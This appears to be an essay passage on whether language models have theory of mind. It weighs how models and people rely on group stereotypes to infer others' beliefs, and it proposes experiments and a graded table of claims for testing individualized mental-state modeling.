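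Good results on theory of mind tests can also be misleading. *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* reports that Llama 2 outperformed people at recognizing faux pas, apparently because it tended to assume that the speaker didn't know something. GPT models did poorly on the same test because they were reluctant to commit to a conclusion, not because they failed to infer it. Assuming ignorance by default works like a group prior applied to everyone, and would look like insight whenever the person really was ignorant. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend that researchers rule out more of these alternative explanations, including associative learning, as they do in animal studies.

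The models in this dispute are old, and current ones may well pass Ullman's variations, but his point about process would still apply. Studies of how models retrieve a story character's belief have begun to address it, though they don't cover beliefs of users.

### People also use stereotypes to read minds

If relying on what is typical of a group means that a model isn't reading minds, then people often aren't either. Westra argues that stereotypes supply character traits, which people use to infer someone's beliefs and desires, and from those their behaviour. For example, an observer who sees a stranger find a wallet full of cash will expect the stranger to want to return it if they think the stranger is honest, and to want to keep it if they think the stranger is dishonest. If the observer knows nothing else about the stranger, they may base that judgement on a stereotype.

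Westra cites studies in which mock jurors found the same testimony less credible from a young child or an elderly person than from a younger adult. The jurors were in effect more willing to attribute false beliefs to people of certain ages. Spaulding, in *Do You See What I See?*, adds that people tend to project their own thoughts onto those who seem similar to them and to use stereotypes for those who seem different. Nobody denies that these people have theory of mind, so a model's reliance on a group prior can't by itself show that the model lacks theory of mind.

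This reply works only if the stereotype contributes to an estimate of what the person thinks. Andrews argues that people can also predict behaviour from a stereotype without attributing any belief, much as the customer predicts the waiter. Westra objects that this doesn't explain why people see different intentions behind the same ambiguous shove, depending on the race of the person who gave it. Both could be right about different cases. (Andrews and colleagues also note that pluralists, who think people understand one another in many different ways, apply the term "theory of mind" to more than attributing beliefs and desires. In that broader sense, even pure lookup might qualify as a small part of it.)

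An experiment could help answer the same question for models. Suppose a chatbot explains passkeys to older users but not to younger ones. Researchers could hold the model's internal estimate of what the user knows constant and change only the user's age. If the answers still differed, age would be affecting them directly. If the difference disappeared, the stereotype would be affecting the answers through that estimate, as in Westra's account.

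### Giving up the stereotype and explaining why

The sceptic can answer that people can abandon a stereotype and say why. Someone might say, "I assumed she had never heard of passkeys, but she told me she set one up last week." Some evidence suggests that people's stereotypes change with experience. Westra describes studies in which McGlothlin and Killen showed children ambiguous pictures, such as one child picking up money behind another. Except at racially mixed schools, children were more likely to see wrongdoing when the possible wrongdoer was Black. Westra also suggests that when little depends on judging someone accurately, people tend to dismiss whatever doesn't fit the stereotype as noise.

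But people often fail to revise their view of someone when they have good reason to. According to Spaulding, they favour information that confirms what they already think, even when they have an incentive to be accurate. She describes two friends, a police officer and a radio producer, who watched the 2014 video of New York police restraining Eric Garner, who died. After four hours of conversation, they still agreed on almost nothing about what Garner had been trying to do. Sceptics should therefore require that a model *can* revise its estimate for a good reason, not that it always does.

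Models meet part of this standard, since they usually answer in line with a fact the user has stated, even when it contradicts a stereotype. It is harder to tell whether they can explain why they abandoned the stereotype. A language model can write a convincing explanation of almost anything, and Riemer and colleagues point out that such explanations may bear very little relation to how the model reached its answer. Researchers could check by removing the fact that the model cites. If the model gave up the stereotype because the user had set up a passkey, removing the sentence about the passkey should return its estimate to the stereotype, while removing an irrelevant sentence should leave the estimate unchanged. Researchers should test people's explanations of their own judgments in a similar way.

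### A graded list of claims

"Theory of mind" is too broad for one experiment to settle. The table breaks it into narrower claims about a model and its user, ordered from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it requires |
|---|---|
| The model detects the user's group | A probe identifies the group more accurately than a classifier that sees only the wording |
| The model uses the group | Changing the encoded group changes the answers, while a random change of the same size doesn't |
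| The model assigns the user mental states typical of the group | Its estimate of what the user knows or wants changes with the group when the rest of the conversation stays the same |
| The model ascribes a mental state to this user | Two users from the same group who have said or seen different things get different estimates, and each estimate fits the right user |
| The model revises that estimate for a reason | The estimate changes with new evidence and changes back when researchers remove it |
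| The model ascribes a false belief to this user | Its estimate follows what the user has witnessed, not the facts, and matched users who saw the update get the true belief |
| The model acts on the false belief | Its reply helps the user who missed the update without anyone asking about beliefs, and editing the encoded belief changes the reply |

The first two claims could be true of a model that represents no mental states, and the third could be true of a model that only looks up stereotypes. The fourth is the first that requires individualized modeling. Evidence for one claim doesn't guarantee the claims above it in the table, because a model can respond well for the wrong reason. For example, a chatbot that mentions every recent calendar change to every user would help a user who missed the new meeting time, but it would also repeat the change to a user who had already accepted it.
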